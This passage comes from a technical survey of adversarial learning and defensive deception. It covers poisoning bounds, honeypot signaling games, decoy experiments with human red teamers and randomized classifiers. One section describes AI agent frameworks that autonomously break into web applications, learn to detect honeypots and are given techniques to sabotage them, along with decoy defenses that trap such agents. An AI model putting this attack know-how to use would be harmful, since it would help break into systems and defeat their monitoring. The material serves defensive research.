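Later work has extended these methods to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons between pairs of options. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) provides the first robustness guarantees for cascading bandits, which learn to rank items from users' clicks.

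### Guarantees against an attacker who watches the learner

Most proven guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker corrupts a data set once, before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give what they believe is the first general method for bounding the damage from an attacker who sees every update and adapts to it. They treat the attack as a planning problem in which the state is the learner's current estimate $\theta$ and each poisoned data point $z$ is an action. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the attacker's gain when the estimate is $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the next estimate. For any function $\lambda$ that gives each estimate a score, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most

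$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

The score can be anything because its changes cancel out over time, leaving only the difference between the last score and the first. The defender has to find a score that makes the bound small.

The running mean is a simple example. Let $\theta$ be how far the estimate has drifted above the true mean, and suppose each update replaces it with $(1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, where $z$ is how far the new point lies above the true mean. Honest points have an average $z$ of 0. With probability $\varepsilon$ the point comes from the attacker, who can choose any $z$ up to $R$. The attacker wants the drift to be large, so $\ell(\theta) = \theta$. If the defender chooses the score $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, every term containing $\theta$ cancels, and the bound is $\varepsilon R$. An attacker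 who supplies 10% of the requests and can exceed the true mean by at most 100 bytes can therefore raise the estimate by at most 10 bytes on average, whatever the attacker learns along the way.

The attacker could move the mean by at most 11 bytes in the earlier case because Kloft and Laskov's detector accepts points within 100 bytes of its current mean, which the attacker has already moved. Here the limit on the attacker's points stays fixed. This makes little difference when the attacker supplies 10% of the data, but it matters much more as that share grows. An attacker who supplies all the data can raise the mean by only 100 bytes under a fixed limit, but can move it indefinitely if the limit moves with the mean. However, a detector with a fixed limit can't follow honest traffic if it changes a lot.

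Bose and colleagues compute such bounds for means in many dimensions and for linear classifiers. They use the bounds to choose settings such as the learning rate, accepting somewhat worse performance on clean data to improve the worst case. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the bound allowed. They also trained a simple model to predict how people rate chatbot answers, and found that badly chosen settings left it vulnerable. They leave deep learning, which large language models use, to future work.

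The guarantee assumes that each data point has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being poisoned, so the attacker can choose what to send but not when. An attacker who saved its messages and sent them all during a quiet hour would control much more than a share $\varepsilon$ of that hour's data, and the bound would not apply.

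## Deception by the defender in computer networks

An intruder who has just broken into a company's network still has to find out which machines exist, what software runs on them and which passwords work. Almost everything they learn comes from machines the defender controls, so the defender can mislead them as they learn, just as an attacker can mislead a filter or a patrol.

A honeypot is a fake machine that has no legitimate users and exists to attract attackers and record what they do. Decoy credentials, also called honeytokens, are fake passwords or keys left where an intruder will find them, and using one reveals the intruder. False system descriptions misreport what a machine is, for example by making a Linux server answer scans as if it ran Windows. Moving-target defense keeps changing parts of the real system, such as its addresses or configuration, so that what the attacker has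 learned goes out of date.

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) sorts methods of defensive deception into six types. Four hide something true, and the other two create a specific false belief.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Adds noise to the sensitive data | Blurring a phone's location before an app receives it |
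| Moving-target defense | Changes the system over time or at random | Moving intrusion detectors between servers |
| Obfuscation | Surrounds real information with useless information | Sending decoy traffic alongside real traffic |
| Mixing | Blends one person's activity with other people's | Passing messages through the Tor network |
| Honey-x | Presents a fake as something valuable | Honeypots and honeytokens |
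| Attacker engagement | Misleads an intruder over a longer period | Letting an intruder stay in order to study them |

A false system description can fall under more than one type, since it can hide a real machine or advertise a fake one.

### The price of moving

Many models treat moving-target defense as a mixed strategy, like the random schedule in the guard game. Pawlick and colleagues report the criticism that these models leave out the downsides of switching, since reconfiguring servers takes work and may interrupt users.

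Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to study a network before it can get in, and each day it spends inside costs the defender 5. A reconfiguration costs the defender $s$ and forces the attacker to start again. If the defender reconfigures every $\tau$ days, where $\tau$ is at least 10, its average daily cost is

$$\frac{s + 5(\tau - 10)}{\tau} = 5 - \frac{50 - s}{\tau}$$

If each reconfiguration loses the defender $s = 20$, its average loss is 2 per day when it reconfigures every 10 days, 3.5 when it does so every 20 days, and 5 when it never does. If $s = 60$, it loses least by never reconfiguring. Reconfiguring reduces the defender's loss only if $s$ is less than 50, the loss it prevents by shutting the attacker out for 10 days.

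More detailed models track the current configuration and the cost of each possible change. Pawlick and colleagues describe one by Feng and others in which the defender could reduce its costs more easily by adding configurations to switch to than by lowering the cost of each switch.

### How many honeypots keep an attacker out

*A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) analyzes honeypots as a signaling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a signal, and the other sees the signal and acts on it. The defender knows which machines are real and which are honeypots, and can make either kind look like the other. The attacker sees only how a machine looks, and then attacks it or leaves.

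Suppose the attacker gains $g$ by attacking a real machine, loses $c$ by attacking a honeypot and gets nothing if it leaves. The loss $c$ covers the tools it gives away and the access it loses when the defender throws it out. Let $h$ be the share of machines that are honeypots. If all the machines look alike, an attack earns $(1-h)g - hc$ on average, so the attacker stays out if

$$h > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

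With $g = 10$ and $c = 30$, more than a quarter of the machines have to be honeypots. If the attacker loses 90 when caught, a little over a tenth is enough, but if the attacker loses only 10, the defender needs more than half. Someone who runs cheap automated attacks from rented computers loses little when one is caught, so honeypots are unlikely to deter them. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) solves a related game for networks that control physical equipment. In that game too, the kind of equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots, and the paper derives the best share for the defender.

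A smaller share of honeypots can still catch attackers. If 10 machines out of 100 are honeypots, an attack earns 6 on average, so the attacker goes ahead. But an attacker that tries 10 machines at random has about a two-thirds chance of hitting at least one honeypot.

In a pooling equilibrium, real machines and honeypots look the same, so a machine's appearance tells the attacker nothing. In a separating equilibrium, they look different, and the attacker can tell them apart. Separation can't last if disguises are free, because if the attacker hit only machines that looked real, the defender would make its real machines look like honeypots. Carroll and Grosu therefore analyze pooling equilibria and hybrid ones, in which a machine's appearance partly reveals what it is.

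Pawlick and colleagues report that separating equilibria can appear when disguising a machine lowers the defender's payoff. The defender leaves its machines undisguised if hiding a real one would lower its payoff more than an attack on that machine would, and if making a honeypot look real would lower its payoff more than catching an attacker would raise it.

The defender can do better if it can commit to a rule for disguising machines. With 10 honeypots and 90 real machines, it could give the honeypots and 29 of the real machines the same unusual look. Honeypots then make up just over a quarter of this group, so the attacker attacks only the other 61 machines. The honeypots catch no attackers, but they protect 29 real machines. Without commitment, the defender would be tempted to give more real machines the protected look, and that look would no longer deter an attacker who expected this.

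### Recognizable decoys

Suppose the attacker has a test that exposes a share $d$ of the honeypots and never mistakes a real machine for one. It avoids the exposed honeypots, so it now stays out only if

$$h > \frac{g}{g+(1-d)c}$$

With $g = 10$ and $c = 30$, a test that exposes 80% of the honeypots raises the required share of honeypots from 25% to 62.5%, so a defender whose honeypots are easy to recognize would have to make most of its network honeypots.

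*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds an imperfect test of this kind to the signaling game. According to Pawlick and colleagues, being able to detect honeypots always helps the attacker and sometimes also helps the defender. This could happen in the example if the defender mainly wants to catch attackers. If 60 of the 100 machines are honeypots and the attacker can't recognize any, it stays out and the defender catches nobody. If a test exposes 48 of them, only 12 of the remaining 52 machines are honeypots, so the attacker comes in and may hit one.

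The attacker in these calculations knows that the defender uses honeypots and how common they are, but not which machines are honeypots. That uncertainty is enough to keep it out. An attacker that didn't know about honeypots would attack everything, which suits a defender that wants to catch it but not one that wants to protect the real machines. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for such cases, the hypergame, in which each side plays the game as it perceives it.

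### Experiments with human attackers

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers, who test organizations' security by attacking it. Each participant attacked their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

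The table gives results for the 123 participants analyzed in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021). EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

| Condition | Participants | Average number of successful exploits reported | Average number of EternalBlue alerts on real machines |
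|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys slowed people down. In the groups that faced them, 35% of network packets went to decoys, and every participant set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Participants who faced decoys without a warning often kept trying attacks that could not work. Their screens showed nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as those of any other group.

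The decoys remained useful even when participants were warned about them. Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, apparently because they went looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

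A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although participants who received it reported fewer exploits on average. One participant in this group complained that the network was "filled with deception", although it contained none.

Participants lost only time by attacking a decoy, so $c$ was close to zero and the signaling game would not predict that they would stay out. The experiment is therefore evidence that decoys delay and expose attackers, but only weak evidence about whether decoys deter them. Some of the delay may have come simply from having twice as many machines to search. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so the results may look more consistent than they were. However, the decoys were very basic, and more convincing ones might have worked better.

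*The Moonraker Study* (2020), another controlled experiment, placed the deception on the machines themselves. The deception prevented computer specialists from completing a particular data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

These experiments used the same deception on everyone in a group. Gonzalez (2019) argues that attackers can often discover honeypots that never change, and sets out to design defenses that adapt to each attacker. Such a defense needs a model of how a person learns. Someone who has attacked ten machines and hit one honeypot might estimate the risk at 10% and continue, while someone who has hit four might give up. A person who has ignored three warnings without being caught will probably ignore the fourth, so a defender who bluffs should save its bluffs for its most valuable machines. But because this defender is again learning from its opponent, a patient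 attacker could pretend to believe every bluff until the defender relied on warnings alone.

### Decoys against AI attackers

ARTEX is an open-source framework in which several AI agents work together to break into computer systems. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) report that it came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it by late August. The researchers tested a defense in which an AI model reads a web application's source code before any attack, predicts where attackers will strike, and designs fake pages and credentials. A fixed program then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak spots, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

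Roh and colleagues tested the defense on applications with known security flaws, without telling the attackers what the flaws were. The table shows the number of tasks in which an attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application, no defense | Real application, with defense | Isolated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX | the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
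| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 tasks in the middle row had no valid run with the defense. The defense usually identified ARTEX quickly, after a median of five or six requests. ARTEX still found attacks that worked, but the defense sent them to the copy.

ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks across two versions of the defense. In five of those reports, it correctly called another item a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

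It is hard to tell how much of the protection came from the decoys. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defense, the program identified the attacker by its attack on a predicted weak spot, which requires no bait. Roh and colleagues also did not test simply blocking the same visitors. They ran each task once per condition, and the program never had to recognize an attacker who came back under a new identity.

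In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of fixing the underlying flaw. The test system had a page that leaked a real access key, and a small AI model attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the model stole the protected records every time. It never stole them when the defender removed the leak or replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions.

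In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had placed decoys elsewhere in the system and left the leak open. A different small model ignored the decoys and went straight for the real key. Both models were much weaker than the best available in 2026, but a stronger attacker would have even less reason to explore decoys when a real way in was open. Roh and colleagues cite a similar result for AgentTrap, which puts fake entry points beside the real one and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

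AI attackers can also learn to recognize honeypots. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave an AI attacker information about how to detect them. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), it then correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without that information. If these figures are the shares of honeypots the attacker detects, and it never mistakes a real machine for a honeypot, the share of machines that must be honeypots to keep it out in the signaling game rises from 29% to 92%.

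Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, build almost the same calculation into an attacker. It gives each machine a score

$$r = bV - (1-b)P$$

where $b$ measures how genuine the machine seems, $V$ is the severity of its security flaw and $P$ is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The attacker subtracts an amount for the computing budget it has already spent on that machine, picks the machine with the highest score, and checks again once it is inside. Xie and colleagues found that this helped the attacker spend its budget effectively in a pool of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines. The test favored the attacker, because the researchers had configured the real machines to allow something that the honeypots blocked, and the attacker could check for it.

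### Official programs

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been running cyber-deception trials with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that organizations found it hard to measure results and to find impartial advice. The NCSC also warned that badly configured tools can miss attacks, create a false sense of security or let attackers in. It plans a much larger deployment, including two million honeytokens.

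About 90% of the organizations preferred not to reveal that they used deception. But the NCSC said there was evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has honeypots, which fits both the signaling game and the Tularosa results. An organization that wants to discourage attackers might therefore do better to announce its honeypots without saying where they are.

ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the trials' results so far as positive, but neither report gives a measured reduction in successful attacks. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged businesses to deploy decoys, according to *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

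### False lessons from a honeypot

Defenders like to learn from honeypots because the data seem to come already labeled. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so the defender can treat everything that happens there as hostile. But an attacker who recognizes the honeypot can decide what the defender learns from it.

Suppose a company retrains its intrusion detector on honeypot traffic. An attacker could adapt the dictionary attack by filling its requests to the honeypot with features common in customers' requests, so that the detector learns to flag customers. The attacker could also use only old methods in the honeypot and save new ones for real machines. Or it could attack only honeypots that look like mail servers, so that the company moves its protection away from the databases the attacker wants.

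Staying in a honeypot to mislead the defender takes effort and may reveal the attacker's presence, so most attackers would probably leave, as Xie and colleagues' attacker does. Giving the defender misleading data makes sense mainly for an attacker who plans to return and knows that the defender retrains on data from the honeypot. However, Cordeiro and colleagues gave their AI attacker techniques for sabotaging honeypots as well as detecting them.

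A defender can reduce the risk by checking what it learns from honeypots against attacks on real machines before acting on it. It can also stop collecting data once the attacker seems to suspect that they are being watched. Pawlick and colleagues describe a model by Horák and others in which the defender decides how long to watch an intruder. The defender's best strategy in this model is to let the intruder stay as long as the intruder is confident of being undetected, and to remove them otherwise.

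### Costs to legitimate users

Decoys give reliable alarms only if legitimate users never touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct access key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Companies increasingly let AI agents use their systems on customers' behalf, so this kind of mistake could become common. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. In these tests, a client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes. Even a block that short could affect innocent people if the system identifies clients by network address, since a whole office may share one.

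A mistake could do more harm in Roh and colleagues' system, which never moves a visitor back from the copy to the real application. A customer sent there by mistake could place an order that the company never receives. Roh and colleagues checked for such mistakes with a program that followed links like an ordinary visitor, and the defense never identified it as an attacker in 117 runs. But unlike real customers, the program did not log in, search or upload files. Roh and colleagues therefore advise operators to expect some false alarms and to keep a way of releasing people from the copy.

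## When the defender gains by randomizing

A defender can make its decisions harder to predict by leaving them partly to chance, much as a decoy keeps an attacker from knowing which machines on a network are real. Randomizing usually makes the defender less accurate, so it helps only if the attacker's behavior changes enough to make up for the loss.

Against data that don't react, randomizing never helps. If 70% of the messages containing a certain word are spam, a filter that blocks all of them is right 70% of the time. A filter that blocks each one with probability 0.7 is right only 58% of the time. In general, if a share $h$ of the people with some feature are qualified and the defender accepts each of them with probability $f$, its expected accuracy is

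$$f h + (1-f)(1-h)$$

This is a straight line in $f$, so the defender can always do as well by accepting everyone or no one.

If people react, $h$ can change with $f$, and an intermediate value of $f$ may be best, just as the guard's maximin strategy was to split its time between the targets.

Randomizing can change an adversary's behavior by hiding which rule will apply, as random patrols do, so that the adversary may prepare for the wrong one. It can also shrink the gain from manipulation. If the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score, a person who knows the chance at every score may find that a higher score isn't worth the effort.

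### A lottery that leaves everyone in place

Braverman and Garg study the second effect. Their defender publishes a probability of acceptance $f(x)$ for each feature value $x$, and people respond before they know the outcome of their own draw. A person moves from $x$ to $x'$ only if $f(x') - f(x)$ exceeds the cost of moving.

In the smallest example, half the people are at 1 and unqualified, half are at 2 and qualified, and moving up costs 0.5. A fixed rule that accepts only people at 2 leads everyone at 1 to move up, and the defender can't raise the cutoff because there is no higher value. Every fixed rule therefore gets half the decisions wrong. If the defender instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, moving up adds only 0.5 to a person's chances, no more than the move costs. Nobody moves, and accuracy rises to 75%.

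In the earlier score example, where 50 qualifies and each point costs 1/3, the defender could raise its cutoff, but a graded rule can still help.

| Score | Qualified? | Cutoff of 52 | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | no | rejected | rejected |
| 49 | no | rejected | accepted with probability 1/3 |
| 50 | yes | accepted after an effort of 2/3 | accepted with probability 2/3 |
| 51 | yes | accepted after an effort of 1/3 | accepted |

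The cutoff makes no mistakes but leads qualified people to spend 1 unit of effort. The graded rule makes 2/3 of a mistake on average, but qualified people spend no effort because each extra point raises their chance of acceptance by at most 1/3.

No rule is more efficient than this one, where efficiency means accuracy minus the effort of qualified people. Braverman and Garg prove that there is always a most efficient rule under which nobody moves. They assume that moving to a less qualified position is free and that a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages. The proof takes any rule $f$ and replaces it with

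$$g(x) = \max_y \{f(y) - c(x,y)\}$$

Under $g$, each person who stays put gets the chance of acceptance they could have reached by moving under $f$, minus the effort of moving. A qualified person's chance falls by no more than the effort they save, and an unqualified person's chance never rises. So $g$ is at least as efficient as $f$, and nobody gains by moving under $g$.

The theorem assumes that the defender weights effort at least as much as accuracy. A defender who cares only about mistakes would keep the cutoff of 52.

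When manipulation is easy, the chances have to rise more slowly and the defender makes more mistakes. The best graded rule loses 1/2 if the cost of manipulation is 1/2 per point, but 3/2 if it is 1/6. A group that finds manipulation harder therefore gets more efficient decisions, as long as the defender can use a separate rule for each group. By the older measure of social burden, the same group was worse off under a shared cutoff.

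Randomizing can even separate people whom no fixed rule can. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, equal numbers of people are at 1, 2 and 3, and only those at 1 are unqualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, but moving from either to 3 lowers a person's utility by 0.9. A fixed rule has to treat people at 1 and 2 alike, so it gets at least a third of its decisions wrong. The defender can instead accept everyone at 3, nobody at 2 and 10% of those at 1. People at 2 then move to 3, because this raises their chance of acceptance from 0 to 1. People at 1 would raise their chance by only 0.9, so they stay, and the defender is right about 97% of the time. The rule is accurate but inefficient, because a third of the population loses 0.9 each by moving to 3.

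### The temptation to drop the lottery

When nobody moves, the defender gets unmanipulated data. In the score example, these data show that everyone at 49 is unqualified and everyone at 50 is qualified. A defender who retrains on them will switch to a cutoff of 50, and the people at 48 and 49 will then move up to it. Ordinary retraining is therefore enough to break the defender's promise, even if the defender meant to keep it.

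Braverman and Garg prove that the same temptation arises with every randomized rule that is more accurate than all fixed ones. Once people have responded, the defender's accuracy is again linear in each probability, so it gains by changing any probability between 0 and 1 unless the people who face that lottery are evenly split between qualified and unqualified. If they are evenly split, the lottery adds nothing to its accuracy, and a fixed rule that rejects all of them does at least as well.

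The law may also rule out randomizing by requiring the same outcome for applicants with identical features. If many colleges judge the same applicants, each has little influence on how applicants behave, so each would prefer to use a plain cutoff and leave the lotteries to the others. The colleges would also have to coordinate their probabilities, because an applicant with a one-third chance at each of three colleges that draw separately has about a 70% chance of getting into at least one.

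### Noise as a commitment

Braverman and Garg's remedy is to move the randomness from the decision to the measurement. Each person has a private signal, such as the test score they would get on average, and the defender sees only a noisy version of it. People can raise the signal with effort, for example by cramming, but they can't control the noise.

In the example with two values, suppose people whose signal is 2 always show a 2, people whose signal is 1 show a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and the defender accepts everyone who shows a 2. An unqualified person already gets in half the time. Raising their signal would add 0.5 to their chances at a cost of 0.5, so they don't raise it. Accuracy is 75%, the same as with the lottery, but the defender no longer has a reason to change its rule. Two thirds of the people who show a 2 are qualified and nobody who shows a 1 is, so the rule is already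 the best fit to the data and is therefore a retraining fixed point.

A defender can work with poor information more easily than it can ignore good information. Braverman and Garg suggest restricting the kinds of information a decision maker receives. The restriction has to be firm, since a college that could ask for a second test score would have a reason to, because averaging the two scores would remove some of the noise.

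Noise can also make decisions fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with the same qualifications but moderately different costs of manipulation, and a defender who must use one cutoff for both. In their example, the most accurate cutoff suits the larger group better, so the defender makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower than the larger group's. With enough noise, neither group finds manipulation worthwhile, and the defender judges both equally well. In some cases, the defender's overall accuracy also rises.

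### Drawing one of several rules

Braverman and Garg's results apply to a single feature, but Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, allow any number. Their defender commits to probabilities over a set of rules and draws a new rule for each person, who has to respond before the draw. This defender can't do worse than with its best fixed rule, since it could give that rule all the probability. Geary and Gouk also state two conditions under which it should do strictly better: the best fixed rule still makes mistakes, and at least two rules tie for best but have no best response in common. They think this is realistic when features are redundant, because equally good rules can then rely on different features.

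An email provider might have two equally accurate spam filters, each of which a spammer can beat with a different change to his message. Getting through is worth 10 to him, and each change costs 6. If he knows which filter is in use, he makes the right change and gains 4. If the provider chooses the filter by coin flip, one change gets him through half the time, for an average loss of 1, and making both changes costs 12, which is more than getting through is worth. He therefore sends the message unchanged, and either filter blocks it.

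But if each change costs only 3, he makes both, gets through every time and still gains 4. The coin flip then achieves nothing, even though both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. Their proof assumes that any response other than the best one against a rule causes fewer mistakes under that rule. That assumption fails here, because a spammer who makes both changes beats each filter as surely as one who makes only the change needed to beat it. For randomizing to help, beating all the rules at once must also be impossible or too expensive.

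Geary and Gouk also show that the defender doesn't need much more data to learn a good mixture than to learn a good fixed rule. As the data grow, the gap between the learned mixture and the best one shrinks at the same rate as it does for fixed rules.

### Responding before or after the draw

The timing of the draw matters a lot when people arrive one at a time and the defender learns as it goes. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, add an adversary who chooses which person comes next and knows the defender's probabilities but not the draw.

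If people also respond before the draw, the defender can do very badly. Take $k$ courses and $k$ possible rules, each of which accepts only applicants who have taken one particular course. An applicant without a course can take any one of them for free, and an applicant with a course can drop it for free, but nobody can do both. The adversary picks the next applicant as follows:

- If applicants without a course have at least an even chance of acceptance, it sends an unqualified applicant who has a course and can drop it.
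- Otherwise, if some course gives at least an even chance, it sends an unqualified applicant who has taken that course.
- If nothing gives an even chance, it sends a qualified applicant without a course.

The defender is wrong at least half the time on average, but at most one of the $k$ rules gets each applicant wrong. With ten courses and 1,000 applicants, the defender makes at least 500 mistakes on average, while the best rule makes at most 100. Braverman and Garg's defender avoids this problem because it faces a known population instead of an adversary who picks the worst applicant for each rule.

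The defender does much better if it announces each draw before the applicant responds, and its average regret then goes to zero. Every so often, it announces that it will accept everyone. Applicants then have no reason to change their features, so the defender sees the true ones and can work out how every rule would have judged them. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that only the adversary is hostile. Applicants want to be accepted, and the defender learns more when it can predict how they will respond. It should therefore hide the draw from the adversary and reveal it to the applicant. A mail provider can't separate the two, because the same spammer chooses the message and disguises it.

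Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improve the regret bounds for announced draws. For $T$ applicants and $n$ rules, they reduce the bound from the order of $T^{3/4}\log^{1/4}(Tn)$ to $\sqrt{T\log n}$, which is the best possible rate even when nobody manipulates. For 10,000 applicants and 1,000 rules, leaving out constants, the bound falls from about 2,000 to about 260. The improvement comes from learning more from rejections, since a rejected applicant who knew the rule must have shown their true features. They also prove that a defender can't always reach this rate without using a rule from outside its list, such as accepting everyone.

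If one of the rules is perfect, their method has the defender, in each round, either use a random rule that has made no known mistake or, less often, accept everyone. If few of the remaining rules are wrong about the next applicant, a random one will probably be right. If many are wrong, accepting everyone reveals all the wrong rules at once.

For larger sets of rules, Hutton and colleagues give a bound on the order of $\sqrt{Td\log k}$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension and each person can move to at most $k$ other feature sets. The best known bound for a deterministic defender is on the order of $dk\log k$. Randomizing gives the better guarantee early on, but once $T$ exceeds about $dk^2$, even a randomized defender must make on the order of $dk$ mistakes in the worst case. With $d = 1$ and $k = 100$, that threshold is about 10,000 applicants.

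### Switching between two classifiers under attack

An attacker, unlike a qualified applicant, gains nothing from an accurate decision, so the defender should hide the outcome of its random draw from the attacker. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study a defender who switches at random between two classifiers. They first point out that if the defender could learn a fixed classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a copy by the same method. But if the defender uses one classifier with probability $p$ and another otherwise, and the two disagree on a share $\delta$ of inputs, even the attacker's best copy is wrong with probability $\delta\min(p, 1-p)$.

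In a targeted attack, the attacker designs one input to beat one of the classifiers. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ if it uses the other. The overall chances of success are

$$\text{aimed at the first: } 1-\delta+p\delta \qquad\qquad \text{aimed at the second: } 1-p\delta$$

The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the defender should set $p = 1/2$, however accurate the two classifiers are.

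If the defender switches at random between two classifiers, using each half the time, the attack still succeeds with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. Two classifiers that each err on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so switching lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 98% at best. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with the Enron email, switching between classifiers that used different features made them harder to copy. This advantage shrank as the defender trained on more mail, because the two classifiers became more alike. An attacker who can find an input that both classifiers misjudge succeeds every time, even if the defender switches.

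Other attacks are indiscriminate and affect a broad range of inputs. Here the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier, because the damage hardly depends on which one the attacker expected. The best choice is therefore nearly always an even split between classifiers or no randomization. Vorobeychik and Li consider ordinary spam closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which uses messages written for a particular victim, closer to a targeted one.

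### The dispute over neural networks

Neural networks can misclassify an image that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) model this as a zero-sum game and prove that it has no equilibrium in fixed strategies if the attacker has even a slight reason to avoid unnecessary changes. The attacker takes images in a narrow strip on the correct side of the classifier's boundary and pushes them across. The images that remain in the strip all belong to the other class, so the defender's best response is to reverse its label there, and the attacker's old plan is then no longer optimal. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter went through a similar cycle.

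Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case guarantee. They tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Under a strong attack adapted to the defense, it classified 55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the game always has approximate equilibria when both sides may randomize, and gives methods for finding nearly optimal mixtures.

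Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenders should avoid randomness when they can. They consider an attacker who needs only one success and can submit the same picture repeatedly. If a randomized classifier labels a picture correctly with probability $p$, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 35% after ten tries and 0.5% after fifty. A fixed version, which reuses the same random noise every time, always gives the same answer to the same picture. If it labels about 90% of pictures correctly on the first try, it still does on the fiftieth.

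One test of this used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the predictions. When the attacker could try repeatedly, its accuracy fell below that of the fixed version, even with 100 copies per vote.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense, by fixing the noise in three published defenses. Two of them, a defense based on an energy model and randomized smoothing with five or more copies, lost almost no accuracy. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when it alternated between two patterns and returned to 88% with three.

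Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning. The drop of 21 percentage points is large, but it may not show a lasting benefit from uncertainty, since a cycle of three patterns is easy to predict. Changing the noise may just have disrupted this particular attack. Similarly, an earlier defense that randomly transformed each picture seemed robust until attackers designed pictures that worked on average across the same transformations.

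Pinot and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average result of one attempt against a mixture of different classifiers, whereas Lucas and colleagues mostly study noise added to a single classifier, and in their repeated-try test one success is enough to beat the defense. Suppose an attacker can beat either of two networks but not both with the same picture. If the defender picks a network by coin flip on each attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of success on one attempt and a 97% chance of at least one success in five. The mixture delays this attacker by a few tries, which helps only if the number of tries is tightly limited.

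In 2025, Geary and Gouk still cited Pinot and colleagues' work as strong evidence for randomizing. They did not consider repeated tries, which give an applicant who can reapply the same advantage they give an attacker.

### When to randomize

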